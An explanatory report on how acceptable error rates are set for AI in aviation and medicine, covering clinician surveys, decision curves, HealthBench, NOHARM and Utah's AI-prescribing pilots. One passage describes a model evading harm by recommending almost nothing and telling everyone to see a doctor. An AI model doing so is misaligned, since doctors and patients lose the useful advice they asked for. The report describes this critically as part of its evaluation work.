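Designers can add a conventional backup, such as one that compares the aircraft's satellite position with a map of restricted areas. If the two systems' errors are unrelated, each can be less reliable than a single system would have to be, as with a car's camera and radar. A network that misses one sign in 100 and a backup that misses one in 50 would then together miss one in 5,000, which meets the limit. But the backup is another system to buy, certify and maintain, and if either system can trigger an alert, the crew gets false alerts from both. EASA also wants evidence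 that the errors are uncorrelated. Fog would impair a second camera as well as the first, but it has little to do with whether a map is out of date.

The "minor" rating depends on the pilot also being a backup. EASA (2026) warns in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little.

A runtime monitor, like SMIRK's safety cage, can switch the alert off when the images look unfamiliar. EASA expects applicants to consider such monitoring, but notes that it is much harder for images than for simple sensor readings. The monitor must also notify the crew, because silently rejecting 1% of real signs would be 50 times the allowance for missed signs. Once notified, the crew know to look for signs themselves, but they lose the alert in the poor visibility where they may need it most.

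Narrowing the operating conditions has a similar drawback. A system approved only for dry days at a few surveyed airports needs less varied test data and will probably make fewer mistakes, but it won't help a distracted crew on a wet night at another airport.

Data collected in service can fill some of the gaps, and EASA asks applicants to decide in advance what to record and which results would show that their assumptions no longer hold. This is practical for the sign detector. A hundred aircraft making two flights a day would pass 15,000 signs in about five weeks, and engineers could compare the recordings with airport maps to find the signs it missed. But five weeks would cover only one season, and the same fleet would need about ten years to test the limit for a major failure.

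## Radiologists and other clinicians: how accurate is accurate enough

EASA's survey of aviation professionals showed which uses of AI they would reject, but not how many errors they would tolerate. Several research groups have asked clinicians how many they would tolerate. Clinicians usually answer with a sensitivity (the share of true cases that a test detects) or a specificity (the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears). In some surveys, they instead say how good the AI must be compared with a human specialist.

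### The figures clinicians gave

*Radiologists’ Expectations of Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer Imaging* (Chu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) reports an online survey of radiologists about software that looks for pancreatic cancer in CT scans. In late 2020, 161 people completed the survey. Asked for the lowest sensitivity at which they would consider using the software, 34% chose 95% and 29% chose 90%. A tool with 90% sensitivity would satisfy 53% of those who answered, and one with 95% would satisfy 87%.

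Many respondents expected more of the software than radiologists achieve. In earlier studies, radiologists' sensitivity for pancreatic lesions ranged from 74% to 96%. Most respondents also wanted the software to find tumours as small as 5 mm, although radiologists miss nearly 40% of tumours under 2 cm.

After a new AI tool for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis got its first patient wrong at a hospital in Copenhagen, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues polled the radiology staff, including secretaries, at a morning meeting. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (2023) reports the results. The staff were asked how often human readers may make mistakes with knee osteoarthritis, and then how often AI may. The 44 people in the analysis accepted errors in 11.3% of cases from humans, on average, but only 6.8% from AI. In an earlier test, human readers had been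 wrong in 10% to 14% of cases and the tool in 13%, nearly twice the rate the staff would accept from it.

Other surveys used specialists' performance as the benchmark. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) received 632 complete responses from ophthalmologists, dermatologists, radiologists and radiation oncologists in Australia and New Zealand. For screening, 64.1% wanted AI to outperform the average specialist, rising to 80.1% for decision support, where the AI advises a specialist.

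It makes sense to demand more of the AI when a specialist is also involved, because a specialist gains little from advice that is no better than their own judgement. A screening tool of average ability could still reach patients who would otherwise see nobody, and the respondents ranked better access to screening as the greatest advantage of AI.

German surgeons were also stricter about treatment decisions than about screening. Pecqueux, Riediger and colleagues (2022), in *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 161 of them "what level of error is acceptable", with answers defined by a doctor's years of experience. For screening, 18% wanted AI to outperform a specialist with more than 15 years' experience. For treatment decisions, such as whether to operate, 27% wanted this and another 32% wanted it to match such a specialist.

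The most recent figure comes from psychiatry. In *AI for mental health*, Fischer, Mann and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight clinicians and then surveyed 45 psychiatrists, psychologists and psychotherapists. They reported that clinicians needed an AI to be about 80% accurate before they would trust its predictions.

### From percentages to patients

Suppose software examines scans from 10,000 patients, 1% of whom have cancer. With 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it finds 95 of the 100 cancers and misses 5. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 patients without cancer, so only about one alarm in 11 is correct.

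At the same sensitivity and specificity, a much larger share of alarms is correct where the disease is common. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* evaluated AI services that look for bleeding in the brain and found a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 87.4%. About a third of the scans showed a bleed, so nearly four alarms in five were correct. If only 1% had shown one, about one alarm in 14 would have been correct. The AI services missed 45 bleeds and raised 293 false alarms, while radiologists who could see the AI's results missed 12 bleeds and raised 4 false alarms.

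A specificity that is acceptable in one setting may therefore be far too low in another. In the pancreatic cancer survey, Chu and colleagues report that 55% of respondents set the minimum specificity at 95%, but their table of results lists the same 78 answers as a demand for fewer than five false positives per cancer found. These requirements are roughly equivalent if 1% of patients have cancer. If one patient in 1,000 has it, a specificity of 95% produces more than 50 false positives per cancer, and keeping the number below five would require a specificity of about 99.5%.

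### Why the answers make weak criteria

Respondents could choose only from the options on the form. The highest specificity offered in the pancreatic survey was 95%, and more than half chose it, so some may have wanted a higher one. The psychiatric figure is also vague, because software can have high overall accuracy and still be poor at predicting rare events such as suicide attempts.

Some answers also contradict each other. When Chu and colleagues asked radiologists to rank several hypothetical systems, they ranked highest one with 99% sensitivity and 75% specificity. That specificity means 25 false alarms per 100 healthy patients, yet only 17% of respondents had said a system with 20 would be useful. More of them approved of a system with five false alarms per 100 (86%) than of one with none (73%). Not everyone answered every question, and some respondents may have assumed that a system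 with no false alarms must be missing cancers.

Few of the people invited took part. The team emailed 7,929 radiologists and technologists and got 173 clicks. Social media brought another 175. In the Australian and New Zealand survey, the response rate ranged from 20.4% among eye doctors to 5.1% among radiologists and radiation oncologists. People interested in AI are probably more likely to answer, and they may be more lenient or better informed than their colleagues.

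Most respondents had little experience with AI to base a number on. In the survey by Scheetz and colleagues, 80.9% had never used AI in their clinical work. In the psychiatric survey, 44.4% had no formal knowledge of AI, and Fischer and colleagues call the 80% an intuitive benchmark that might change with training. Surveying people who have used a tool avoids this problem. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* asked radiologists who had used the tool whether the time spent reviewing false positives outweighed the tool's benefits. Neuroradiologists were more likely than others to think it did, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

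The averages can also obscure wide disagreement. In the Copenhagen poll, the standard deviation of the acceptable error rate for AI was 8.8 percentage points, larger than the average. Lenskjold and colleagues left out one person who would have accepted errors in 80% of cases from AI and 30% from humans. Including that person would raise the averages to about 8.4% for AI and 11.7% for humans, narrowing the gap by a quarter.

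The most serious weakness is that the questions did not specify the consequences of an error. The Copenhagen question about "mistakes" did not distinguish between missing arthritis and reporting it in a healthy knee. The pancreatic survey mentioned a "second look" at false positives, which could mean a few seconds of a radiologist's time or more tests for the patient. Respondents also did not have to define an error, whereas physicians do when they write rubrics for medical language models.

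### Decision-curve analysis

Decision-curve analysis makes explicit how much errors matter. The analyst first asks how likely cancer must be before a doctor would order further tests. Suppose the answer is 5%. Among 20 patients with that level of risk, one has cancer, so the doctor is willing to test 19 people without cancer to find the one who has it. A false alarm therefore counts for 1/19 as much as a cancer found.

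In general, if the doctor's threshold is a probability p, the formula is:

Net benefit = cancers found − false alarms × p / (1 − p)

At a threshold of 5%, the net benefit for the 10,000 scans in the example is 95 − 990/19, or about 43. The software is therefore as useful as a test that finds 43 cancers with no false alarms. Analysts usually divide the net benefit by the number of patients.

The table compares this software with two other combinations from the pancreatic survey, again for 10,000 scans and 100 cancers.

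| Sensitivity / specificity | Cancers found | False alarms | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 1% | Net benefit at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 95% | 90 | 495 | 64 | 85 | 89 |
| 95% / 90% | 95 | 990 | 43 | 85 | 93 |
| 99% / 75% | 99 | 2,475 | −31 | 74 | 94 |

Which system is best depends on how many false alarms someone would accept to find one more cancer. The radiologists' favourite, with 99% sensitivity, finds four more cancers than the 95% system but raises 1,485 more false alarms, or about 370 for each extra cancer. That preference is hard to reconcile with wanting fewer than five false alarms per cancer.

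The analyst repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds and plots the results as a curve, alongside the net benefit of ordering further tests for everyone and for nobody. The software with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a higher net benefit than either alternative for thresholds between about 0.06% and 8.8%. A doctor who would order tests only above a 10% risk should not use it, because its net benefit would be negative. A usable criterion is therefore that the system must have a higher net benefit than current practice at every threshold that reasonable doctors hold.

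Someone still has to decide which thresholds are reasonable, and that depends on what the further tests involve. A doctor would order another scan at a risk of cancer too low to justify a biopsy. Patients may choose a different threshold from their doctors. The basic formula also counts every cancer found as equally valuable, although some would never have harmed the patient.

### Choice experiments

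Researchers can use choice experiments to estimate such trade-offs without asking for a threshold. These experiments measure how much weight people give to features such as accuracy, speed and cost.

*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 of these experiments, covering 30 uses of AI in health care. Effectiveness, which includes accuracy, mattered most in 17 of the 30. It came first for a group of 66 US radiologists and a group of 91 US primary-care providers, both asked about AI for breast imaging. Another experiment used time to measure the preferences of 82 Australian radiation-oncology staff. Keeping accuracy at its current level instead of letting it fall was worth 111 minutes to them, and having the AI assist staff instead of acting autonomously was worth 32 minutes.

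These weights depend on the options that the researchers offer. In one Chinese experiment, accuracy ranged from 60% to 100% while the time to a diagnosis varied by only half an hour, so accuracy was likely to get more weight. None of the studies checked people's choices against what they do in practice.

Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, used a related method in which people rank scenarios instead of choosing between pairs. They recruited patients with macular disease, which damages central vision, through a charity's newsletter. The scenarios varied in four ways: whether a person or an AI read the eye scan first, how often the reading was wrong (5%, 10% or 20%), how soon the result came, and whether a person, an AI or nobody checked it. Participants ranked 13 of the 54 possible combinations.

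Clinton and colleagues used the rankings to calculate a utility score for each option. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 5% raised a scenario's utility by 1.79. Adding a human check raised it by 2.55, and adding an AI check by 2.39. Whether the first reader was a person or an AI made almost no difference on average. By these scores, patients would prefer an AI that errs in 10% of cases and is checked by a second AI to a person who errs in 5% and is not checked.

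This result calls for some caution, partly because participants may have assumed that a check would reduce the stated error rate further, and so counted some of the benefit of accuracy twice. Only 181 of the 374 people who started the survey finished it, and some said the ranking was too difficult. The study also used a single error rate, so it cannot show how many needless eye injections patients would accept to avoid one missed case of active disease.

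The choice of error rates also shows how later studies can come to rely on weak figures. Clinton and colleagues justified their three levels partly by citing the 6.8% and 11.3% from the Copenhagen poll, so the answers of 44 people at a morning meeting helped to determine which error rates patients could choose from two years later.

### Where patients and clinicians differ

Clinicians, patients and the public all care about accuracy. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, clinicians also valued response time and how they interacted with the system, while patients and the public cared more about cost. AI errors also affect the groups differently. A false alarm takes up a radiologist's time, but the patient has to live with the worry and undergo the tests. Zhang and colleagues caution that some of the differences in preferences may come from the experiments, which covered different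 diseases and offered different options.

Patients also seem less insistent than specialists that AI must beat the best humans. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine that an AI would diagnose their rash from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of visits and chose one visit from each pair. Compared with an AI worse than a general practitioner, an AI that matched a general practitioner raised the probability of choosing a visit by 19.1 percentage points, one that matched a specialist raised it by 24.8 points, and one that beat a specialist raised it by 32.5 points.

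Having a clinician present added 18.4 points, while improving the AI from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist's added 13.4. These figures are averages over all the other features, so they do not show exactly how people would choose between two particular visits. But they suggest that a developer could gain more acceptance by keeping a clinician in the room than by improving an AI that is already as good as a general practitioner.

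Some patients would prefer a radiologist even if AI were more accurate. In *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, a survey at a breast clinic, this preference was more common among patients aged 50 or over than among those under 40.

Patients' answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, skin patients in one experiment gave more weight to whether an AI could explain its diagnosis than to its accuracy. But when members of British citizens' juries had to choose between a more accurate system and a more explainable one, 86% to 92% chose the more accurate one for health care.

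### When a nurse relies on a wrong answer

Surveys about the accuracy of AI leave out the person who uses it. An AI's mistake does no harm if a nurse notices and ignores it. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, tried to include this step in a simulation. The basic formula is:

Error rate = R × (1 − A)

Here R is the probability that the nurse follows the AI, and A is the AI's accuracy. In the simulation, when the AI is 90% accurate, novice nurses with complex tasks follow it about 94% of the time, so 9.4% of decisions are wrong. To keep errors below 10%, the AI must be at least 89% accurate. For experienced nurses with simple tasks, 81% is enough.

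Tajima acknowledges that these figures only illustrate the method. The link between accuracy and reliance comes from experiments in which 3,502 online workers used software to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Tajima assumed the effects of experience and complexity instead of measuring them in nurses. The 10% target is also an example, so the 89% figure doesn't establish what error rate is acceptable.

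The basic formula also assumes that nurses are always right when they overrule the AI. Tajima tested a second version that adds the nurse's own errors:

Error rate = R × (1 − A) + (1 − R) × (1 − N)

If experienced nurses' accuracy without the AI (N) is only 70% on simple tasks, even a perfect AI cannot bring errors below 10%, because in the model they overrule it in over 40% of cases. Better teamwork between nurses and the AI can matter as much as better software. If novice nurses doing complex tasks caught half of the AI's mistakes, the AI accuracy needed to keep errors below 20% would fall from 78% to 52%. A hospital would therefore need to test nurses and the AI together.

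### The margin in a breast-screening trial

A Swedish trial called MASAI tested clinicians and AI together. In ordinary Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, AI sorted mammograms into those that needed one reader and those that needed two, and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI.

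The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. The investigators set this margin at 20% in the protocol, so the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates could be no higher than 1.20.

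There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI-supported method passed. It would have failed with a margin of 15%, because the confidence interval included increases of up to 18%.

A margin of 20% would have allowed about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women. Accepting this risk makes sense only if the new method brings another benefit. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, and screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Researchers can in principle derive a margin by estimating how many more missed cancers would cancel out the benefits to patients.

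The MASAI results also show how unrealistic the survey figures can be. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. A 90% sensitivity requirement would have ruled out the AI-supported method even though it found more cancers than two radiologists without AI. The comparison is loose, because the 90% came from a survey about a different cancer and the trial tested AI and radiologists together. But unlike a fixed percentage, a non-inferiority margin is based on how well the current method works.

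Clinicians' preferences would not have led to this design either. *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening* surveyed 47 Swedish breast radiologists. Only six preferred to use AI for sorting mammograms, while 21 wanted it to replace one of the two readers and 14 wanted it in addition to both.

Patients have had more say in a British trial called EDITH, which plans to include 660,000 women. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's public registration, gives two criteria. Screening with AI should find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, a figure the researchers chose to match the improvement in MASAI. It should also recall no more than two more women per 1,000 for further tests, a margin they set in consultation with patient and public representatives.

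If a method just met both criteria, one of the two additional women recalled would have cancer and the other would not. One false alarm per cancer is stricter than the five in the pancreatic survey, but this ratio applies only to the change from current practice.

### Should AI meet a stricter standard than people?

The staff in Copenhagen thought so, and there are good reasons for caution. The software hospitals use is usually locked, so it can't learn from its mistakes as a person can. One faulty product can also affect every hospital that buys it, whereas a radiologist's weaknesses affect only that radiologist's patients. It is often unclear why the software made a mistake, which makes the next one hard to predict. It is also unclear who would be liable, which was the second greatest concern among the specialists Scheetz and colleagues surveyed.

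A stricter standard for software can harm patients if it leads a hospital to reject a tool that would have improved their care. Chu and colleagues point out that software could fall short of their respondents' demands and still help radiologists find more cancers. Software also doesn't get tired. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate fewer errors from software partly because they mistrust it, or because they extend goodwill to human colleagues. They add that experts disagree about which knees have osteoarthritis, so some of the software's "errors" may only be differences of opinion.

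The reasons for caution mostly concern errors that are hard to predict or that always affect the same patients, and a lower average error rate does not solve either problem. Software that is wrong in only 6.8% of cases could still be wrong about nearly everyone in a small group, much as SMIRK's safety cage mostly failed on one construction worker. It would be more useful to hold AI to the same average error rate as people, but require more evidence that it meets that standard, set separate limits for groups of patients, and monitor it once it is in use.

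A stricter average makes more sense when the AI replaces a check that people used to provide. The Copenhagen tool was meant to sort patients without immediate supervision, although staff later read all the images. Lenskjold and colleagues nevertheless conclude that AI need not always have a lower error rate than people, particularly where staff are scarce. Their tool was supposed to free radiologists for more complicated scans. That might justify a few more errors on knees if the radiologists prevented enough errors with the time they saved, but the poll did not ask about this.

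## Medical language models: criteria written and applied by physicians

The knee software in Copenhagen gives one of a few possible answers, so the staff could count how often it was wrong. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, writes paragraphs of advice. Asked about a painful knee, it may name the likely cause and suggest a sensible exercise, but also give too high a dose of a painkiller and leave out the warning that a hot, swollen knee with a fever needs a doctor the same day. A single accuracy figure is a poor measure of an answer that is mostly right but contains a dangerous error and omits a warning.

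Researchers therefore ask physicians for a rubric, a list of criteria for grading the answer to one question. For the knee question, a physician might give 10 points for the warning about fever, 5 for the likely cause and 3 for the exercise, and deduct 8 for the excessive dose. The answer above would earn 5 + 3 − 8 = 0 of 18 possible points. With a safe dose, it would earn 8, or 44%.

Physicians probably find writing and applying these criteria easier than answering the surveys of acceptable error, because they have a patient's question in front of them and don't have to name a percentage. But someone still has to decide what score is good enough.

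### HealthBench

In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a collection of such rubrics. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. It contains 5,000 health conversations on seven themes, including emergencies, and its criteria cover five aspects of an answer, such as accuracy and completeness. Each criterion can add or subtract up to 10 points, and an answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

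The physicians wrote the criteria, but a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides whether each answer meets them. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI compared these decisions with physicians' own and found that the model agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. The Decoder puts the number of criteria at 48,000, so physicians could hardly grade every new model by hand.

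That result offers limited reassurance because it depends on how often the physicians agreed with each other. If two physicians differ on a quarter of the criteria, a grader can differ from each of them just as often and still pass the check.

The best models' average score doubled within a year, but it drops by about a third when only the worst of several answers to the same question counts. This matters because a patient usually gets only one answer. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that the models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

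HealthBench also includes answers by physicians as a human benchmark. In September 2024, physicians could improve the models' answers by editing them, and physicians working without AI scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians' answers. This doesn't show that the models are better doctors, because a rubric with about ten criteria favours long, thorough answers, and a busy physician may leave out advice that seems obvious.

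The successor, HealthBench Professional, came out in April 2026 and uses real conversations between clinicians and ChatGPT. At least three physicians reviewed each example, in three rounds, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores at launch:

| Who or what wrote the answers | Score | Points above or below the physicians |
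|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
| Physicians, with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

Developers have released stronger models since then. The first two rows use the same model, but their scores differ by 11 points, which is more than the gap between GPT-5.4 and the physicians. A hospital that set a minimum score would therefore have to apply it to the product it buys, not to the underlying model. OpenAI, which built the test and sells the highest-scoring product, sets no pass mark.

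### NOHARM: rating the harm of each action

For their benchmark in *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked physicians what could happen to a patient if a doctor followed a model's advice exactly, including when the advice leaves something out.

The cases come from messages that primary-care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists in 2023 and 2024. The team chose 100, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details to hide the patients' identities. Eight language models then proposed 17,278 actions a doctor might take, some sensible and some harmful, which the team reduced to 4,249 by merging duplicates. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each action without seeing one another's ratings, giving 12,747 ratings in total.

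The physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more means a doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A score of 3 or less means a doctor should not take it, so recommending it is an error of commission. Scores from 4 to 6 are uncertain. An error is severe if the action scored 1 or 9, moderate if it scored 2 or 8, and mild if it scored 3 or 7. The team counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

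The table uses the example of a simple bladder infection to show how the points work. The actions come from an example by Wu and colleagues, but the scores are made up for illustration.

| Possible action | Score | Error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a standard antibiotic | 8 | Moderate if left out | 8 |
| Order a urine test | 7 | Mild if left out | 1 |
| Explain when to come back | 7 | Mild if left out | 1 |
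| Order an unnecessary scan | 3 | Mild if recommended | 1 |
| Send the patient to the emergency department | 3 | Mild if recommended | 1 |
| Prescribe an opioid for the pain | 2 | Moderate if recommended | 8 |

Severe errors, of which this case has none, have a weight of 24. A model's recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that it recommends, and its precision is the weighted share of its recommendations that are appropriate. The main score, F1, combines the two:

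F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer that recommends the urine test and explains when to come back, but leaves out the antibiotic, has perfect precision and a recall of 2/10, so its F1 is 33%. An answer that recommends only the antibiotic has an F1 of 89%. If every action counted equally, the first answer would score 80% and the second 50%.

The weights matter a great deal, and the physicians didn't choose them. Wu and colleagues tried many combinations and picked 1, 8 and 24 because the ranking of the models stayed stable around those values. That is a good reason if the purpose is to rank models, but it doesn't show that one severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones. A hospital would need to know whether it is before using the score as an acceptance criterion.

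### How often the advice could do severe harm

The main results cover 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Depending on the system, the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools did best, with no significant differences among them. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer who had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion. She wants to continue, and her doctor asks whether she can. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead, with preventive drugs, a slower drip, frequent checks and a warning about the risk. Gemini's answer looks careful and would earn points on a rubric that rewarded monitoring and counselling,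 even though its main recommendation is dangerous.

Wu and colleagues also calculated that a doctor who did nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models. The other 63% apparently had no action that all three physicians considered vital. If four fifths of the worst model's severe errors were omissions, it left out a vital action in about half of the cases that had one.

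A high average score doesn't rule out such errors. In a hypothetical test, every case has one vital action with a weight of 24 and eight minor ones with a weight of 1 each. Model A always recommends the vital action but only half of the minor ones, so its F1 is 93% in every case. Model B gives a perfect answer in 95 cases out of 100 and leaves out only the vital action in the other five. Its F1 is 40% in those five cases but averages 97% overall. Model B ranks higher, although it could severely harm one patient in 20 and model A could severely harm none.

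An acceptance criterion would therefore need a separate limit on severe errors, as SMIRK did for misses and false detections. NOHARM could test such a limit only roughly. The full benchmark has 1,100 tasks because each case also comes in ten variants, but a model that fails on one version of a case tends to fail on the others. Given the correlations that Wu and colleagues report, the 1,100 tasks provide as much information as roughly 115 to 185 independent ones. By the rule of three, a model that made no severe errors could still have a true rate of around 2%.

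The variants also test robustness. They contain changes that specialists had judged irrelevant to the right advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. Every model did worse on the variants.

### Caution, thoroughness and disagreement

A model can avoid harmful recommendations by recommending very little. It might tell everyone to see a doctor, which protects its developer but is little help to a doctor asking for advice. Nearly all the models in NOHARM had better precision than recall, so incomplete advice was a bigger problem than wrong advice.

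But the benchmark may reward thoroughness too much. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their grader, also a language model, is strict and often counts an action as omitted when the answer only implies it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might do without being told. The physicians rated only medical harm to the patient, so an unnecessary test counts against an answer only if the test itself is harmful, whatever it costs. However, penalising long answers hardly changed the ranking.

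The physicians seem to have agreed closely. Their three ratings fell within two points of each other for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. However, ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement by this measure. Physicians who give those ratings agree that a doctor should take the action, but disagree about whether omitting it would do mild or severe harm. The figure also seems to exclude actions in the uncertain middle of the scale, where one would expect the most disagreement.

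Before the rating began, specialists reviewed advice that other specialists had given to real patients. In 61% of cases, they made minor changes to the advice or added missing case details. Most of the raters worked in academic hospitals, and a panel of rural family doctors might have written a different rubric.

The grader agreed with physicians slightly more often than physicians agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.80 versus 0.78). These figures measure agreement on whether an answer contains an action, which is easier to judge than how harmful the action is. Wu and colleagues also checked whether graders favour models from their own developer. OpenAI's models still ranked first when Claude or Gemini graded the answers, which somewhat weakens the suspicion that they lead only on OpenAI's own tests.

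*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes replacing the physicians' ratings with those of a jury of language models, because annotation by physicians is hard to scale. This would make testing new models much cheaper, but physicians would no longer decide what counts as harm in each case. If the jurors had learned the same mistaken advice as the model under test, they might also approve it.

### When a doctor reads the advice

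NOHARM's harm rates apply to a doctor who follows the model's advice completely. To see what doctors actually do, Wu and colleagues gave 101 American generalist physicians six cases each. For two cases they could use only conventional resources, for two they could also consult GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked.

Access to AI improved the physicians' plans, but these still scored lower than those of many AI systems working alone. The physicians often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 gave them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the model's.

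This experiment gives limited support to the common argument that requirements on the model can be weaker because a doctor will catch its errors. Doctors may well reject a dangerous suggestion, but most of the severe errors were omissions, and doctors cannot easily notice that something is missing if they haven't thought of it themselves. The physicians also had little reason to be selective, since they were writing plans for a study rather than treating patients. In a clinic, they might have good reasons to drop some of the recommendations.

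### Utah: less supervision at each stage

Utah's regulators set their criteria on live patients instead of a benchmark. On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Users photograph their face and fill in their medical history. The software, which is not simply a chatbot, scores the acne and chooses from eight creams and gels. Human supervision decreases in three stages:

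1. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. Utah requires two physicians, who decide independently.
2. For the next 400, the AI sends the prescription itself and a physician reviews the decisions every week.
3. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

The patient numbers come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), and the conditions for moving on come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and must not have missed any "hard stop", a rule that excludes certain patients, such as those who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

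The company may propose these benchmarks, but the office and the state's licensing division have to approve them, with advice from outside clinicians. The office doesn't explain why it chose 95%. It requires more evidence where a mistake would do more harm, and acne creams are relatively low-risk. Nolla's chief executive told reporters that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

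Having two criteria is sensible because a disagreement about which of two creams to prescribe hardly matters, whereas a missed pregnancy might, and an average would mix them together. But 100 patients provide little evidence of whether an AI meets either criterion. If each patient counts as one independent decision, an AI with a true agreement rate of 92% would reach 95% about 18% of the time. Nolla claims more than 96% in its internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. At exactly 96%, it would fall short of 95% about 21% of the time.

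The strength of the evidence on hard stops depends on how many patients should have been stopped. If there were 30 and the AI stopped them all, it could still miss up to about 10% of such patients in future. The office mentions "hundreds of cases", and patients have weekly check-ins, so there may be more decisions than patients. But repeated decisions about the same person add less evidence than decisions about new patients.

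In its answers, the office gives no error rate that would stop the pilot. A company that falls short of a benchmark cannot advance. After a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure, the AI's independent prescribing pauses, physicians resume full review, and the company must report the incident within 24 hours. The office can also end an agreement at any time and for any reason. In *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, it asks applicants for a plan to return to an earlier stage if performance gets worse.

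These triggers are better at catching a dramatic failure than a gradual decline. If the AI wrote 500 prescriptions a month and 1% were wrong, a random monthly check of 50 would find no errors in about three months out of five. Complaints, check-ins and the outside audits the office requires might reveal the problem sooner.

### What the medical bodies objected to

The American Medical Association opposes letting AI prescribe on its own. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that such systems should meet very high standards, as people must, and doubted that AI could. He had objected to an earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. He told Fortune (2026) that medicine also involves "judgment, context, and accountability". More data showing that AI agrees with physicians would not answer that objection, because a system could agree with them every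 time and still not be accountable for its decisions.

Utah's medical licensing board also objected to the Doctronic pilot. In an April 2026 letter, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) explains that the state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal, so it considered the pilot to be operating safely already. This addressed the worry about the present but not about later stages, when physicians would check only a sample of renewals. The state also complained that the board had written the letter outside a public meeting.

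The criteria have since become stricter. Doctronic could originally move to the second stage after 250 renewals in total. Its list covered 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, so the company could have advanced with little more than one renewal per drug, or with all 250 for the same few drugs. It now needs 250 renewals within each group of medications, and each group advances separately. The state also removed two drugs from the list.

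The board had complained that nobody consulted it about Doctronic. Nolla met with the board before getting approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. The board's objections therefore gave it a say, and they also changed some of the numbers.

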